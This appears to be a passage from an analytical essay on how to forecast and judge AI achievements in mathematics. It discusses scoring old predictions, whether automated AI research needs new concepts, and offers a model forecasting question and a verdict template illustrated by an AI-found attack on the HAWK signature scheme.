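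### Moving the standard, and lowering it

Epoch AI rates problems cautiously because it would be disappointing to downgrade one after somebody solved it. Yet by the end of July it had removed from its list two problems that AI had solved, because they weren't notable enough. GPT-5.4 Pro had been the first to solve one of them, a question about hypergraphs, which generalise networks. Epoch AI may well have been right about both problems, but a forecaster who had predicted that an AI would solve a problem on the list should still get credit.

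To improve a standard without changing it for an old forecast, people should score the old question as written, then publish a new one and explain what the old one failed to measure. "Can AI settle a famous conjecture?" and "Can AI create a new concept?" are different questions, so someone can answer yes to the first and "not yet" to the second without being evasive, unless they had named the conjecture as their test for new concepts.

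In July, Romik made a prediction specific enough to be proved wrong. He expected at least one dramatic new result from AI within a year, but thought any breakthrough proofs would be fairly short and mostly counterexamples or rare objects. The dramatic result arrived, but the work behind it ran to 17 million lines, so he was wrong about length. Binder found that explicit counterexamples make up only about a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the problems people resolved in the past decade. The number theorist Andrew Sutherland said in Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* that if an AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians' jobs would be "the least of our problems". Nobody can score that warning, because he didn't say what he expected to happen next or by when.

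The opposite mistake is to treat every solved problem as evidence of a new kind of ability. Soon after GPT-5.4 Pro solved the hypergraph problem, Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reported that three other models could also solve it at least sometimes. The ability was already fairly common, but someone had to try it on the right problem. Thirty-two famous solutions could likewise all come from the same ability.

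Prediction markets may have made this mistake after the Riemann proof. Mowshowitz quotes a report that the price on somebody resolving P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% within about a week. He thinks 5% was too low but calls the rise an overreaction. The Riemann proof is a good reason to expect more from AI on hard problems in general, but it is much weaker evidence about a problem that may need different ideas.

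### Does automated AI research need new categories?

Whether the work requires new concepts matters most for forecasts of AI systems that improve AI. The lack of a clear example of an AI system producing a new concept in mathematics is a reason to expect slower progress if improving AI requires new concepts, but it hardly matters if the work requires only a very large number of new instances and transfers.

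Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". He thinks this includes making better AI. A developer can measure whether a change makes training cheaper without asking whether the idea is original, and small gains can multiply. If 1,000 changes each cut the cost of training by 0.1% and don't interfere with each other, the cost falls to

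0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

of what it was. About 2,300 such changes would make training ten times cheaper, as much as one spectacular new idea might.

Someone who thinks new categories are necessary can reply that the changes will interfere with each other and that the easy ones will run out. If better AI depends on a theory nobody has, many small savings will not supply it. Testing could also be a bottleneck, because developers may have to train a large model to find out whether an idea works at full scale. Binder's rough estimate is that AI solved nine open problems for an average of $110 each in computing, excluding outliers such as Navier–Stokes, but training a large model costs vastly more.

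Past cases don't clearly support either side. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, came out in 2017 and reorganised the field, but its central mechanism, attention, had been used for translation since 2014. Compared with the closest earlier work, the transformer was a combination of existing ideas, though its effects make it look more like a new category.

The autumn's mathematical results support the view that instances and transfers can achieve a lot. Known ideas were enough to settle the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and Binder found that AI resolved famous problems at least as fast as obscure ones. It is therefore risky to assume that automated AI research will stall until a machine invents a new concept, though these results don't show that small gains can continue indefinitely. Forecasters should ask directly about output, such as whether AI-designed changes will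 halve the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance, and ask separately about new categories.

### A model question

*Will an AI system introduce a new mathematical concept, in a result released between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028, that other researchers then use on a different problem?*

- *Problems.* The result must settle one of the 100 highest-ranked problems in Binder's list that are still open on 1 January 2027. The question links to a saved copy.
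- *Correctness.* Independent checkers accept a Lean proof of a statement that specialists have approved.
- *New category.* The proof defines a concept that no earlier public work contains. By the judging date, at least two papers by people with no ties to the developer use the concept to prove something that does not simply follow from the original theorem.
- *Prior art.* Everything public before the result's release counts, in any language. Unpublished work does not.
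- *Autonomy.* People may choose the problem, encourage the system and check the proof. The new definition must come from the AI, and the judges must see full logs. Without them, the answer is no.
- *Judges.* Three specialists, named before the question opens and independent of every AI developer, decide by majority. Each names the closest earlier document.
- *Survival.* The judges decide on 31 December 2030. If earlier work that contains the concept surfaces before then, the result does not qualify. If it surfaces later, the scores stand and the site adds a correction.
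- *Default.* If the judges cannot agree that a result qualifies, the answer is no.

A "no" would mean only that nobody had shown a new category by the deadline. Galois's groups would have failed a test this short.

### A verdict template

The same choices work for a result that already exists. The example is Anthropic's attack on the HAWK signature scheme.

| Entry | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
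| Claim and date | One narrow sentence | A faster way to recover HAWK keys, 28 July 2026 |
| Correctness | The check, and who can repeat it | Recovered HAWK-256 keys sign messages, and anyone can test this |
| Closest earlier work | One document, and what it lacks | van Gent and Pulles's 2025 paper, which lacked a usable symmetry |
| Exposure | Sources the evaluator ruled out, and those still possible | The model read the literature; outsiders cannot inspect its training data |
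| Contributions | Who supplied the decisive idea | Claude Mythos Preview; a person gave mostly general advice |
| Novelty | New instance, transfer or new category | Transfer, with an original step |
| Significance | Effects so far, graded separately | The designers withdrew HAWK |
| Survival | Time since release, and any corrections | Four months, with no earlier version found |
| What would change the verdict | Evidence for a higher or lower grade | Higher if the method breaks unrelated schemes; lower if an earlier paper used the same symmetry |
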